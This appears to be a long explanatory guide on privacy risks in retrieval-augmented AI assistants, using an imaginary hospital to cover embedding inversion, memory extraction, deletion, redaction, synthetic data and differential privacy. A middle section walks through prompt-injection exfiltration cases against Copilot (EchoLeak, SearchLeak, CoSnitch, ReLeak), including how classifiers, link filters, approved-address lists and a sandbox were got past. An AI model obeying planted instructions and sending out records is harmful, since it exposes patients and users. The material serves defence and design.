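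Adding random noise to each embedding is the simplest defence. In one test by Morris and colleagues, a small amount of noise made search results about 2 per cent worse and cut the reconstruction score to 13 per cent of its original value. But they had trained the attack on embeddings without noise, and they warn that an attacker who trained on noisy ones might do better. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number does not work, because the attacker can cancel the multiplication by rescaling each embedding to length 1 (*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, 2026). Nouyep and colleagues undid secret rotations with a few hundred pairs of original and transformed embeddings.

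A hospital should not treat embeddings of patient records as anonymous. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Embeddings fail that test, because an attack can recover most full names from the embeddings of short notes. Elaasar and Lopes conclude that stored embeddings need access controls and retention rules suited to the text they came from. Storing the text separately still helps, because someone who steals only the embeddings has to reconstruct the text and gets only part of it, but the embeddings need the same login, private network and deletion date as the patient records.

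### Copies in caches, logs and memories

To save time, some assistants also keep a cache of past answers outside the vector store and reuse one when a new question is similar enough. Suppose the clinician asks about Maria Keller's warfarin dose, and a billing clerk later asks the same thing. The cache can return the saved answer without running a search, which bypasses the search's permission filter. It could also answer a colleague's question about Martin Keller's dose with Maria's, because the two questions are so alike. The hospital should restrict each saved answer to the person who received it, or not cache answers about patients.

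Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, describe a similar risk in the model's working memory. During a conversation, the server keeps the conversation's processed text on its graphics processors. A snapshot of that memory, if exposed during debugging or a move between servers, could reveal an entire telemedicine transcript to unauthorized staff. The audited chatbot leaked information between users in a simpler way, by showing new visitors the questions of earlier ones in its question box.

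Logs can grow larger than the corpus. The imaginary hospital sends 250,000 chunks to the model each month. If it logs every prompt in full, the log will hold 3,000,000 copies of chunks after a year, three times as many as the vector store. Engineers who aren't allowed to open patients' charts may be able to read all of these copies. The hospital can instead log who asked, when, and the ID of each chunk. An investigator can then see who received which record and look up the text under the usual permissions. But if someone has since changed a chunk, engineers will find it harder to work out why an answer was wrong.

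Some assistants, known as agents, carry out tasks in several steps and save past requests with the solutions that worked. For each new request, the agent retrieves the most similar past ones as examples. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could obtain other users' requests. They attacked an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records and another that shops online, each with 200 stored requests. Their prompts told the agent to output the retrieved examples in its usual output format, such as search terms on a shopping site.

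With 30 prompts, Wang and colleagues extracted 50 of the 200 stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The health agent retrieved four old requests at a time, so 30 prompts could have retrieved at most 120. They retrieved only 55 different ones, because many prompts brought up the same requests, and the agent revealed 50 of them. Overlap between searches therefore limited the attack far more than the agent's omissions did.

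The design of the health agent's memory strongly affected how much it leaked. The agent leaked 8 requests when it retrieved one example at a time and 59 when it retrieved five. Switching it from comparing requests by spelling to comparing them by meaning cut the leak from 50 requests to between 19 and 27. A memory of 50 requests leaked 31 of them, while a memory of 500 leaked 59, which is more requests but a smaller share.

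Wang and colleagues assumed that all users shared one memory. The hospital should give each user a separate memory, so that an attacker could extract only the attacker's own requests. An agent's saved requests need the same permission recheck as old conversations and saved answers.

### Deleting one patient

Suppose Maria Keller asks the hospital to remove her data from the assistant, and the hospital agrees. It keeps her medical record, as the law generally requires, but has to delete every copy it made for the assistant. Darapaneni and colleagues treat "remembered" information as a separate state from information that a system has collected or retrieved, and this state raises its own questions about how long to keep the information. The table uses illustrative numbers and assumes that the log holds a year of full prompts, with an average of 60 chunk copies per patient.

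| Copy | Number for Maria | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 20 | Patient number on each chunk |
| Embeddings | 20 | Stored with the chunks, or linked by chunk number |
| Cached answers | 2 | Chunk numbers saved with each answer |
| Prompt log | 60 chunk copies | Chunk numbers, if the log includes them |
| Conversation histories | 12 | Chunk numbers, then a search for her name |
| Agent memory | 3 saved requests | A search for her name and patient number |
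| Backups | Some or all of the above, in each backup | Date of the backup |

The hospital first has to stop importing Maria's file, or the next update will recreate the chunks. It can then delete her chunks and embeddings together. Many vector stores only hide a deleted entry at first and remove it during a later clean-up, so an administrator should confirm that the clean-up has run. If the assistant uses a knowledge graph, the hospital also has to delete any relationships that mention Maria. Deleting the entire cache is simplest, since the only drawback is that the assistant has to repeat some searches.

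Text that staff typed themselves is harder to find. A nurse may have asked about "the woman in bed 12 on warfarin", with no name or patient number, and an agent may have saved the request. No search will reliably connect that to Maria. The hospital can only be sure of removing such text by deleting all conversations and memories after a fixed period, for example 30 days. If another company hosts the model, any copies it holds must also expire, and the hospital depends on the retention period in its contract with that company.

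Maria's chunks will usually also stay in the backups until those expire, because editing a backup is difficult and could damage it. If the hospital restores a backup before it expires, the chunks will return. The hospital therefore needs to keep a list of deleted patient numbers, stored apart from the backups, and delete those patients' chunks again after every restoration.

To check the result, an administrator should search each store directly for Maria's name and patient number. Asking the assistant about her is unreliable, because the permission filter or the ranking could hide a chunk that is still there.

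## Keeping planted instructions from sending records out

A login and a private network protect the hospital's stored records from break-ins. But an outsider with no account may be able to make the assistant send records out by emailing an employee a planted instruction. Once the assistant's search retrieves the email, the model may follow the instruction, even if the employee never opened the email.

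### From an email to a leak

Suppose the imaginary hospital lets its assistant search staff email as well as patient records. An outsider sends the clinician a message about warfarin research that also contains an instruction to the model. A week later, she asks about Maria Keller's warfarin dose. The search returns four chunks from Maria's file and one from the email, because the email is about the same drug. The model receives the developers' instructions, her question and all five chunks as one continuous text. It can't reliably distinguish commands from material it should only read, so it may follow the outsider's instruction and put Maria's diagnosis into a web address.

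A web address can carry any text, and whoever runs the server it points to can read that text in the server's log. If the answer shows the address as a link, the diagnosis leaves the hospital when the clinician clicks it. If the answer uses the address for an image, her browser automatically tries to fetch the image and sends the diagnosis with the request. The assistant could also save the address in a file, and another program might fetch it later.

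Every permission check has worked, because the clinician may read Maria's file and the assistant searched on the clinician's behalf. How much leaks depends on what else the assistant can do. A basic system searches once per question, so only the other four chunks it retrieved can leak. An assistant that can run further searches might follow an instruction to look for more, and could reach all 2,000 of her patients' chunks as well as her mailbox.

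In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) calls the combination behind these attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. By then, similar attacks had appeared in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three would stop the theft, but people buy assistants partly because they combine all three.

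### The Copilot disclosures

The best-documented cases concern Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found the first, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) described the discovery in June 2025 and warned that the technique might work on other retrieval-augmented assistants. The attack is "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the attacker's email or click anything, only ask Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the message.

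EchoLeak got past several protections in a row. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the email evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting planted instructions. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but it missed the attack's link, which was in a less common format. The browser then fetched an image automatically. A content security policy, which lists the addresses a web page may load material from, should have blocked that request, but the request went through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passed it on.

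A flaw in Copilot could have let an attacker take anything it had gathered to answer a question, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May.

SearchLeak, an attack that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link opened Copilot's search page with the attacker's command already entered as the question (Varonis, *SearchLeak*, 2026). The attack used no planted message, so an assistant that never searched email would have been just as exposed. Copilot then searched whatever the victim could read, including email, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Stolen emails could include the one-time security codes that protect other accounts.

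Copilot had a safeguard that turned any web code in an answer into plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. That request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the approved list. Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address from its own servers, where the browser's restrictions did not apply.

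CoSnitch, from August 2026, also began with a click on a malicious link, but it affected the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft lists the affected product as "Copilot Web" and credits three people, one at Varonis, one at Microsoft and one with no listed employer, which suggests that more than one party had found the flaw. According to breached.company, Varonis had reported it the previous December, and the attack could reach a victim's Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar if the victim had connected them. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack also tampered with Copilot's memory. In any assistant that remembers past conversations, a command saved to memory could take effect long after the victim had closed the page.

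On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three start with an unread email, which Copilot retrieves when the victim asks an ordinary work question. They differ in how the data leave:

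- Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Bing fetched it.
- Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's own background software later processed the file and followed the link, so nobody had to open it.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data straight to an outside server. Copilot runs such programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network connection, but the researchers got around the restriction.

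| Disclosure | What the victim had to do | What an attacker could reach | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Whatever Copilot had gathered for its answer | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click a link | Work email, calendar and files | By 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Click a link | Connected Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar | By 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, by program | Ask Copilot a question | Confidential work data | 17 September 2026 |
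| ReLeak, by saved file | Ask Copilot a question | Confidential work data | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, by image | Ask Copilot a question | Confidential work data | 15 November 2026 |

Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the image route stayed open for 87 to 109 days after Microsoft learned of it. Customers could do little in the meantime except limit what Copilot could search, because Microsoft made all these fixes on its own servers.

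Nobody has reported that criminals used any of these flaws. Microsoft said this about EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Microsoft's records list CoSnitch and SearchLeak as not exploited (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026). Cato said the same about ReLeak. These statements are only moderately reassuring, because in several of the attacks the data left through Bing or Teams, and a company watching its own network would have seen ordinary traffic to Microsoft. Microsoft was much better placed to look for signs of theft.

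The companies that found these flaws have a commercial interest in publicizing them. Cato sells security for AI assistants and agents, and Sobers's *Overview of Varonis for Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a Varonis product made specifically for Copilot. But Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaws, so there is little reason to doubt that they existed. The companies' commercial interest is a better reason to be cautious about their predictions of how often such attacks will happen. The list of cases named here is also incomplete, since GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another command injection flaw from March, which affected Copilot's mobile apps.

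Staff and security software have a chance to stop an attack that needs a click, although the SearchLeak link led to a genuine Microsoft site and would have passed most checks. Training staff to avoid suspicious links does nothing against EchoLeak or ReLeak, because the victims were only using the assistant as their company intended.

### Defences and what got past them

The most obvious defence is a classifier that examines incoming text and blocks anything that looks like a command to the model. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier in 2025, and according to Faisal, Microsoft's protections against planted instructions failed to block any of the three ReLeak attacks a year later. A classifier still stops crude attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of malicious emails (an illustrative figure) and an attacker sends 100 different versions. If each has an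 independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The attacker may not need to send 100 emails to the hospital, because anyone can buy the same assistant and test messages on their own account first. HackingPassion quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of attack is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

Developers can also mark retrieved text as untrusted. The software puts each chunk between special markers, or changes its appearance in some consistent way, and tells the model never to follow instructions found inside. This takes very little effort and probably makes many attacks harder. But the rule about the markers is itself an instruction, which the model may fail to follow. Cato attributed ReLeak to Copilot's inability to reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions, which is the distinction marking is meant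 to provide. Marking would not have helped against SearchLeak, because the command arrived as the user's own question. A simpler remedy for that attack is to let a link fill in the question box but have the assistant wait for the user to read the question and press a button.

Blocking records from leaving can work even after the model has obeyed the attacker. Microsoft had several such blocks, but the disclosed attacks got past them. EchoLeak got past the step that removed links, and SearchLeak got past the step that cleaned answers because it ran too late. Both got past the list of approved addresses by using an approved Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by early June, but within three months Cato had reported another route through Bing. ReLeak's other two attacks avoided the displayed answer by using a saved file and a program.

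Varonis recommends cleaning each piece of an answer before the browser displays it, and checking the approved list for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users. A hospital building its own assistant can be stricter by displaying answers as plain text with no images. The server can create citations from the retrieved chunks' ID numbers, so that the model never writes a web address. The hospital can also remove outside links from saved files before any other software opens them. If the assistant needs to run programs, the hospital should run them on a machine with no route to the internet, and test that no route exists. Staff would lose pictures and clickable links in answers, which matters little for questions about patient records.

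The remaining defence is never to let a single session read both text from strangers and confidential data. The Copilot disclosures did not test this, because Copilot is designed to search a person's incoming mail and confidential files together. If it had kept them apart, attackers could have stolen far less through the emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak. Separation would not have stopped SearchLeak, where the attacker's text came through the question box.

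It is hard to separate confidential material from outside text when an assistant searches email, because most mailboxes contain both. One option is to keep them apart within each conversation. Once the software retrieves a message from an outside sender, it stops searching confidential files for the rest of that conversation, and once it retrieves a confidential file, it excludes outside messages. An employee could then no longer ask the assistant to use an internal price list in a reply to a customer's email. The software would also have to treat forwarded messages, attachments and saved memories as outside text if an outsider wrote any part of them, and it will sometimes fail to recognise them.

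### An assistant that reads strangers' bug reports

Separation is easier when outside text arrives through a single channel. Suppose a software company's security team receives 600 bug reports a month through a public web form and keeps a list of 40 severe flaws it has not yet fixed. Engineers use one assistant to search both and check whether a new report describes a known problem. Anyone can submit a report, and attackers would pay for the list of unfixed flaws.

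Suppose an attacker submits a plausible report about the login page, with an instruction planted in the middle. An engineer later asks, "Have we seen this login bug before?" The search returns the report along with four tickets about unpatched login flaws, because they are on the same subject. The attacker can choose which secrets are retrieved with the instruction by choosing what the report is about. If the model obeys the instruction and the answer can load an image, the attacker receives details of flaws that can still be exploited against every customer.

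Checking the engineer's permissions would not help, because the engineer is allowed to read everything involved. The team also cannot reject every report that contains commands, because genuine reports are full of code and commands, and a report about a flaw in an AI product may have to quote a planted instruction to explain it.

The company can replace the assistant with two that share no corpus, memory, cache or login:

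1. The intake assistant reads one report at a time and cannot search anything. It fills in a form with the product, version, component, type of flaw and apparent severity, choosing each entry from a fixed list.
2. The tracker assistant searches the list of unpatched flaws and answers engineers' questions. It can read the completed forms but never the reports themselves.

The fixed lists are essential. If the intake assistant wrote a summary in its own words, it could follow a planted instruction to copy that instruction into the summary, where the tracker assistant would read it. With 20 products, 50 components, 30 types of flaw and five levels of severity, the form allows 150,000 combinations for each version, none of which can contain a command. A malicious report can still cause errors in the form, such as a severe flaw marked as minor, so an engineer should check the severity of each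 report, or at least of a regular sample.

The intake assistant has to start afresh with each report because many reports describe real flaws that nobody has fixed. If it could search all 600 reports, a stranger could plant instructions in one that make the assistant send them the others. When the assistant can read only the attacker's report, the worst it can do is send the attacker's own words back.

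Engineers still need to find duplicates, but they can do so without letting a language model read both texts. Ordinary software can turn the report into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, compare it with the embeddings of the tickets, and show the engineer the ticket numbers of the five closest matches. This comparison is only arithmetic, so it cannot carry out an instruction. The attacker may be able to influence which tickets come up, but only the engineer sees the result.

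The company loses the single assistant's explanations, such as a note that a new report matches an old ticket except for the browser, with a suggestion to reuse last year's fix. An engineer now has to open the report and the tickets and compare them. Engineers also have to write each new ticket in their own words, because pasting in the stranger's text would put any planted instruction into the tracker. If 60 of the 600 reports become tickets and each takes ten minutes to write, writing them takes ten hours a month.

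Someone in a hurry will eventually paste a report anyway, or ask the tracker assistant to explain one. Tickets may also contain customers' error logs or comments from outside contributors. The tracker assistant should therefore also be unable to send data out, which means no images, no web addresses written by the model, and no programs with network access. This redesign is based on how the attacks work, but no experiment has tested it, so the team should test it before relying on it. The team can submit harmless planted instructions through the public form, such as one asking the model to include a particular nonsense word, and check whether that word appears in the tracker assistant's answers or in requests leaving the company's network.

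## Removing or disguising identifying details

Permission filters, private networks and limits on outgoing links control who can reach a record and where its text can go. An organisation can also change the records so that anyone who obtains a passage learns less about the people in it. It can delete or replace identifying details (redaction), have a language model write substitute records (synthetic data), or add randomness so that no single record affects the output much (differential privacy). All three make some questions harder to answer, because the details that identify a patient are often the ones a clinician needs.

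### What redaction misses

Redaction software looks for names, dates, addresses, account numbers and similar details, then deletes each one, replaces it with a label such as "[PERSON]", or substitutes an invented value. Telephone numbers have a recognisable format, but finding names usually requires a model that uses context to distinguish a patient called Rose from the flower.

A tool that finds 99 per cent of identifiers can still let thousands through to the model. If each of the imaginary hospital's 1,000,000 chunks contains two identifiers, the tool misses 20,000 of the 2,000,000. About 2 per cent of chunks then still contain one, which means roughly 5,000 of the 250,000 chunks sent to the model each month.

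A patient with 20 chunks, each containing two identifiers, has 40 identifiers. If the tool misses 1% of identifiers and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33, or about one patient in three. In practice the misses will cluster, because a tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it in all 20 chunks. Fewer patients will then be exposed, but those who are will have identifiers left throughout their files.

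Catch rates in tests are often lower than 99 per cent. Driouich, Cao and Thomas (2025), in *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation*, tested a GPT-4.1 redaction step on benchmark sentences about health, work and personal details. Its accuracy was between 75 and 90 per cent for most types of identifier, including 86 per cent for first names and 90 per cent for hospital names. At 90 per cent, the hospital's tool would miss 200,000 identifiers. Newer models should do better, but real clinical notes are full of misspellings, initials and nicknames, which are harder to catch.

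Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, measured how much private information redaction misses and how much it reduces usefulness. They tested 300 BBC news articles, 300 Enron emails and 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using Microsoft's redaction tool, Presidio, to delete identifiers from either the documents or the finished answers. To measure leakage, they asked the system to list the private details in each text, and a language model scored from 0 to 100 how much of the list came from the original. To measure usefulness, they compared summaries made with and without redaction on two scales where 1 is a perfect match.

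| Measure | What Presidio redacted | News | Emails | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak score | Documents | 8 | 31 | 40 |
| Leak score | Answers | 23 | 38 | 57 |
| Same wording | Documents | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Same wording | Answers | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Similar meaning | Documents | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Similar meaning | Answers | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Redacting the documents leaked less, but the summaries kept half or less of the original wording. Much of that difference is rewording rather than lost content, because the model writes a new summary from a redacted document, whereas deleting names from a finished summary leaves the other words in place. When Bodea and colleagues compared meaning, the two approaches differed by 0.05 at most. *Redakto* (2026), which presents a redaction tool for use with language models, likewise reports no substantial loss of usefulness in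 most cases.

Redacting only the answers also leaves the original text in the vector store, the prompts and the logs. But the experiment did not test how redacting the documents themselves affects search, because the software selected each document with a filter.

### Purchases that identify a customer

Records can be identifiable even after every name is removed. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall*, published in Science in 2015, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card purchases by 1.1 million people, without their names or card numbers. The shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out about 90 per cent of the cardholders, and knowing the approximate prices made it easier.

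A rough calculation shows why so few purchases are needed to identify someone. Suppose 500 of a bank's 1,000,000 customers use a particular shop on a given day. Knowing that a person bought something there that day narrows the search to 500 customers. If shopping trips were independent, each of these customers would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of also matching a second known purchase at a similarly busy shop, so on average only 0.25 of them would match by coincidence. In practice, people return to the same shops near home and work, so it usually takes a few more purchases.

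The attacker must already know four of a customer's purchases, but a colleague who shares lunches and train journeys with the customer may know that many. If the bank's assistant can search transaction histories where names are replaced with labels such as "Customer 4417", the colleague can ask for the history containing those four purchases and read the rest of it, including any payments to a pharmacy or clinic.

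In a 2016 reply in Science, David Sánchez and colleagues argued that established anonymisation methods can prevent this. These methods make the data less precise until several customers look the same. De Montjoye and colleagues had found that coarser data still gave little anonymity, so the dispute is partly about how much precision to remove. A bank could use very coarse data to study spending by region and month, but not to investigate a disputed payment.

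### When the clinician needs the name

If a hospital replaces patients' names with "[PERSON]", thousands of chunks may say "[PERSON] went home on warfarin". A clinician who asks what dose Maria Keller went home on may then get a stranger's dose, and she couldn't tell from the text that it was the wrong patient's. Removing dates can also mislead her. One of HIPAA's two methods for de-identifying records requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including most dates more precise than a year, so she couldn't tell last week's dose from one prescribed earlier the same year.

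Staff can't use a redacted record when they need to act on one person's details, for example to check an allergy, phone a patient with a test result, or tell apart two patients with the same name. The permission filter has to protect these records instead.

The hospital can still hide the name from an outside company that hosts the model. Its server replaces "Maria Keller" with a code, "Patient A", before sending the chunks, then restores the name in the answer. The code must be the same in every chunk sent with one question so that the model can connect them. It should change between questions so that the company cannot easily assemble a file on her. The hospital holds the key linking codes to names, so under the GDPR it must still treat the coded text as personal data.

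### Replacement records written by a model

A synthetic record is meant to keep the useful content of a case while changing the details that identify the person. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated such records in two stages in *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data*. In the first stage, a language model listed the most important features in a few samples and extracted those features from every record. A model then wrote a new record from each extract. In the second stage, another model compared each new record with the original to find contact details or facts that might point to one person. A further model revised the record until it passed this check.

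The method was tested on 200,000 online conversations between doctors and patients. With GPT-3.5 writing the answers, 250 attack questions extracted 75 pieces of private information from the original conversations, 42 from simple paraphrases, 12 from the first-stage synthetic records and none from the checked synthetic records.

Answers based on the synthetic records scored 0.094 for overlap with real doctors' replies, compared with 0.079 for answers based on the originals. But the model scored 0.077 with no records at all. Since the original records barely helped, this test could not have shown how much useful content the rewriting removed. Retrieval helped more on four sets of general-knowledge questions, where the effect of the synthetic text ranged from a 10 per cent gain to a 17 per cent loss.

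A patient with a rare history may still be identifiable after this kind of rewriting. Suppose the hospital has treated only one beekeeper who had a stroke after a severe reaction to stings. The model can change his age and town, but it has to keep the stings and the stroke for the record to remain useful. Anyone who knows him could recognise the story. The checker can detect a leftover telephone number, but it is given only the rewritten record and its original, so it can't detect that no other patient has a similar history.

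Before rewriting a case, the hospital can reduce this risk by counting how many patients share its main features and leaving out combinations shared by fewer than, for example, 11 patients. But physicians often search old records because a case is unusual, so this may remove the details they need. The hospital must also keep protecting the original records, because in the design that Zeng and colleagues tested, the search still finds the original and then passes its synthetic version to the model.

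### How differential privacy limits one record's effect

Differential privacy compares what a system would output with and without a particular record. Let D and D′ be two corpora that differ by one record, M the system, and S any set of possible outputs. The system satisfies the definition if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every such pair and every S. Epsilon (ε) sets how much one record can change the probability of an output, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, no output can be more than about 11 per cent likelier with the record than without it. At ε = 0 the records would have no effect on the answers, so there would be no point in searching them.

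Epsilon also limits how much an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a neighbour's record is in a clinic's corpus. Seeing an output could raise that estimate to at most about 7 per cent at ε = 2, but to more than 99 per cent at ε = 10.

It is hard to write fluent text under such a limit, because every word the model chooses could reveal something. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, avoid the problem by protecting a short list of keywords and writing the answer from those:

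1. The search retrieves the documents closest to the question, 80 in the main tests.
2. The model answers the question once for each document, seeing only that document.
3. The software counts how many of the 80 answers contain each word.
4. It ranks the words by count and looks for a large gap between one word and the next, with some randomness in the choice. The words above the gap are the candidates.
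5. It checks, again with random noise, whether the gap is larger than two. If so, it releases the words above the gap. Otherwise it releases nothing.
6. The model writes the final answer from the question and any released words, without seeing the documents.

The threshold is two because changing one document changes only one of the 80 answers. One word's count may fall by one while another's rises by one, which narrows the gap between them by at most two. If the gap is larger than two, the same words have the highest counts whichever document changes.

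Suppose a physician asks which blood thinner the hospital usually prescribes after a hip replacement. The drug's name might appear in 60 of the 80 answers and a patient's name in only one, so the method releases the drug's name and almost certainly withholds the patient's. For the same reason, it can't answer a question about Maria's dose, which would appear in a few answers at most.

Tang and Wang tested the method on two sets of 100 general-knowledge questions, with Wikipedia as the corpus. On the first set, a small Llama model without documents scored 21.7 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers. With the method, it scored 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, models generally did no better than without documents. At ε = 3, a much larger model scored nearly as high as it did with unprotected retrieval.

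Most correct answers in these sets were one to four tokens long, which suits a keyword-based method. Summarizing a hospital stay would be a much harder test. The researchers proved the privacy guarantee but did not test the system by attacking it, and the guarantee covers only a single answer.

### One patient's privacy budget

Suppose the hospital sets epsilon at 0.1 for each chunk and each question. Maria has 20 chunks, so epsilon for all of them together is 20 × 0.1 = 2 per question. Epsilon adds up across questions, so after ten it reaches 20. The guarantee then gives Maria almost no protection, because it allows a set of answers to be e²⁰, or about 485 million, times more likely with her records in the corpus than without them.

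Differential privacy can also fail to protect data in practice when epsilon (ε) is high. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, attacked an earlier differentially private system that searched a collection of web text. Nothing leaked at ε = 1, but 203 items leaked at ε = 20, compared with 358 from an unprotected system.

Adding up epsilons gives a safe upper limit, and tighter formulas can sometimes lower it. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, reports that 100 answers at ε = 1 come to about 84 under the best general formula, not 100. At ε = 2 they come to 199.6 instead of 200, and above that the saving almost disappears. It is much larger for small epsilons. For T questions at ε each, a standard formula gives

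total = ε√(2T ln(1/δ)) + Tε(e^ε − 1).

For 1,000 questions at ε = 0.1, with δ at one in a million, tighter accounting lowers the total epsilon for a single chunk from 100 to about 27. But Maria's epsilon is 2 per question, so tighter accounting would barely lower her total over ten questions.

Methods designed for many questions reduce the total more. In *Private-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each document its own privacy budget. A question uses part of that budget only if the document is relevant enough, and a document with no budget left is excluded from the search. In their main tests, 100 questions at ε = 10 would have totalled 1,000 by simple addition, but no document's total exceeded 10.

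Wu and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 exchanges between patients and doctors. At ε = 10, one version gave better answers than a model without documents. The score of an attack designed to identify which exchanges were in the corpus fell from about 0.6 to 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing.

One approach lets each document contribute to only one question. That could be dangerous in a hospital. If a nurse asks about Maria's penicillin allergy in the morning, the document that records it may be unavailable when a doctor asks in the afternoon. Zhang calculates that under this rule, a document relevant to 1 per cent of questions has an even chance of being unavailable after about 70 questions.

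Another approach uses the whole privacy budget before anyone asks a question. Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, group the documents by topic, using noisy word counts. A language model then writes new text from each group, scoring possible next words against each document and combining the scores to choose each word, so that no single document has much influence. The assistant searches only this synthetic text, so questions use no more of the budget.

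They tested this on artificial medical records with 100 invented diseases. Using synthetic records at ε = 10, the assistant named the right disease in 61 to 67 per cent of answers, depending on the model, compared with 85 to 87 per cent using the original records. When they asked 100 questions meant to extract patients' names, the assistant revealed 81 to 90 names from the original records and about one on average from the synthetic ones. However, for diseases that appeared in no more than 30 documents, accuracy was below 1 per cent with the one model they checked. Differential privacy protects the beekeeper by leaving out his unusual illness, so the synthetic records can't help a physician treat the next patient who has it.

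Both methods protect individual documents rather than people, so a limit of 10 per document could mean 200 for a patient with 20 documents. The hospital could merge each patient's records into one document, but Zhang points out that this changes what the search finds and what the model reads. A guarantee that covers a smaller unit than a document can be weaker still. Bodea and colleagues also tested a tool that randomly replaced words, with epsilon set to 1 per word. Its leak scores were 44 to 71, worse than those for deleting identifiers.

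Differential privacy also prevents an assistant from showing its sources. Whatever its epsilon, a differentially private system can display an identifiable original record with a probability of at most delta. If clinicians want to check the assistant's answers against the discharge letter, the records need a different kind of protection.

One argument for accepting large epsilons is that real attacks may do much worse than the mathematics allows. At ε = 10 the guarantee permits an almost perfect attack, but the attack Wu and colleagues tried did no better than guessing. This evidence is useful but covers only the attacks they tried on that corpus, whereas a small epsilon limits every attack based on the system's answers.

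### Random projection and encrypted search

Yao and colleagues argue that a system may not need formal guarantees to stop practical attacks. They multiply every embedding, including those of questions, by the same secret table of random numbers, which shortens the embeddings while roughly preserving their similarities. In tests on Enron emails, this cut leaked personal items from 217 to 3. On European court cases, one model's leakage fell from 21 to 2 per cent, while its score for correct answers fell only from 97 to 95 out of 100, but a smaller model's score fell from 97 to 67.

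The method has no formal guarantee, and the tests excluded attackers who have the embeddings. The system still gives the model original passages, so the projection can keep a record out of the answer only by changing which passages the search finds. A hospital would therefore need to check that the search did not return the wrong patient's records.

Encrypted search protects records from the company that runs the database. With homomorphic encryption, a server can compare an encrypted question with encrypted embeddings without decrypting either. To avoid revealing which records match, the server generally has to process every record for each question, which is slow for a large collection. A hospital using this method then decrypts the results, so the encryption doesn't stop staff from seeing more than they should.

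### Matching the treatment to the question

Differential privacy works best for statistics over many people. Suppose a bank wants to know how many of its 10,000 business clients missed a loan payment, and the answer is 640 (illustrative figures). The database can add random noise to this count from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, the average error is two clients, which is too small to matter to the bank. Each client changes the count by at most one, however many records the bank holds on them, so the problem of Maria's 20 chunks does not arise.

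The same noise would protect the hospital's two HIV patients over 80, whom a researcher could otherwise detect by subtracting one count from another. With separate noise of that size on each count, the difference could easily be zero or five. The system should save each noisy count and return it when someone repeats the question, because otherwise they could average the answers to remove the noise. Each new count still uses some of the budget.

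| Use | Suitable treatment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's chart or one customer's account | A permission filter, with codes in place of names if an outside company hosts the model | The permissions have to be correct |
| Statistics over many customers or patients | Differential privacy | The budget limits the number of different statistics |
| Common patterns in past cases | Synthetic records, with differential privacy if many people will search them | Rare cases may identify someone or disappear |
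| Teaching cases and incident reports for wider sharing | Redaction, then review by a person | The remaining facts may still identify someone |

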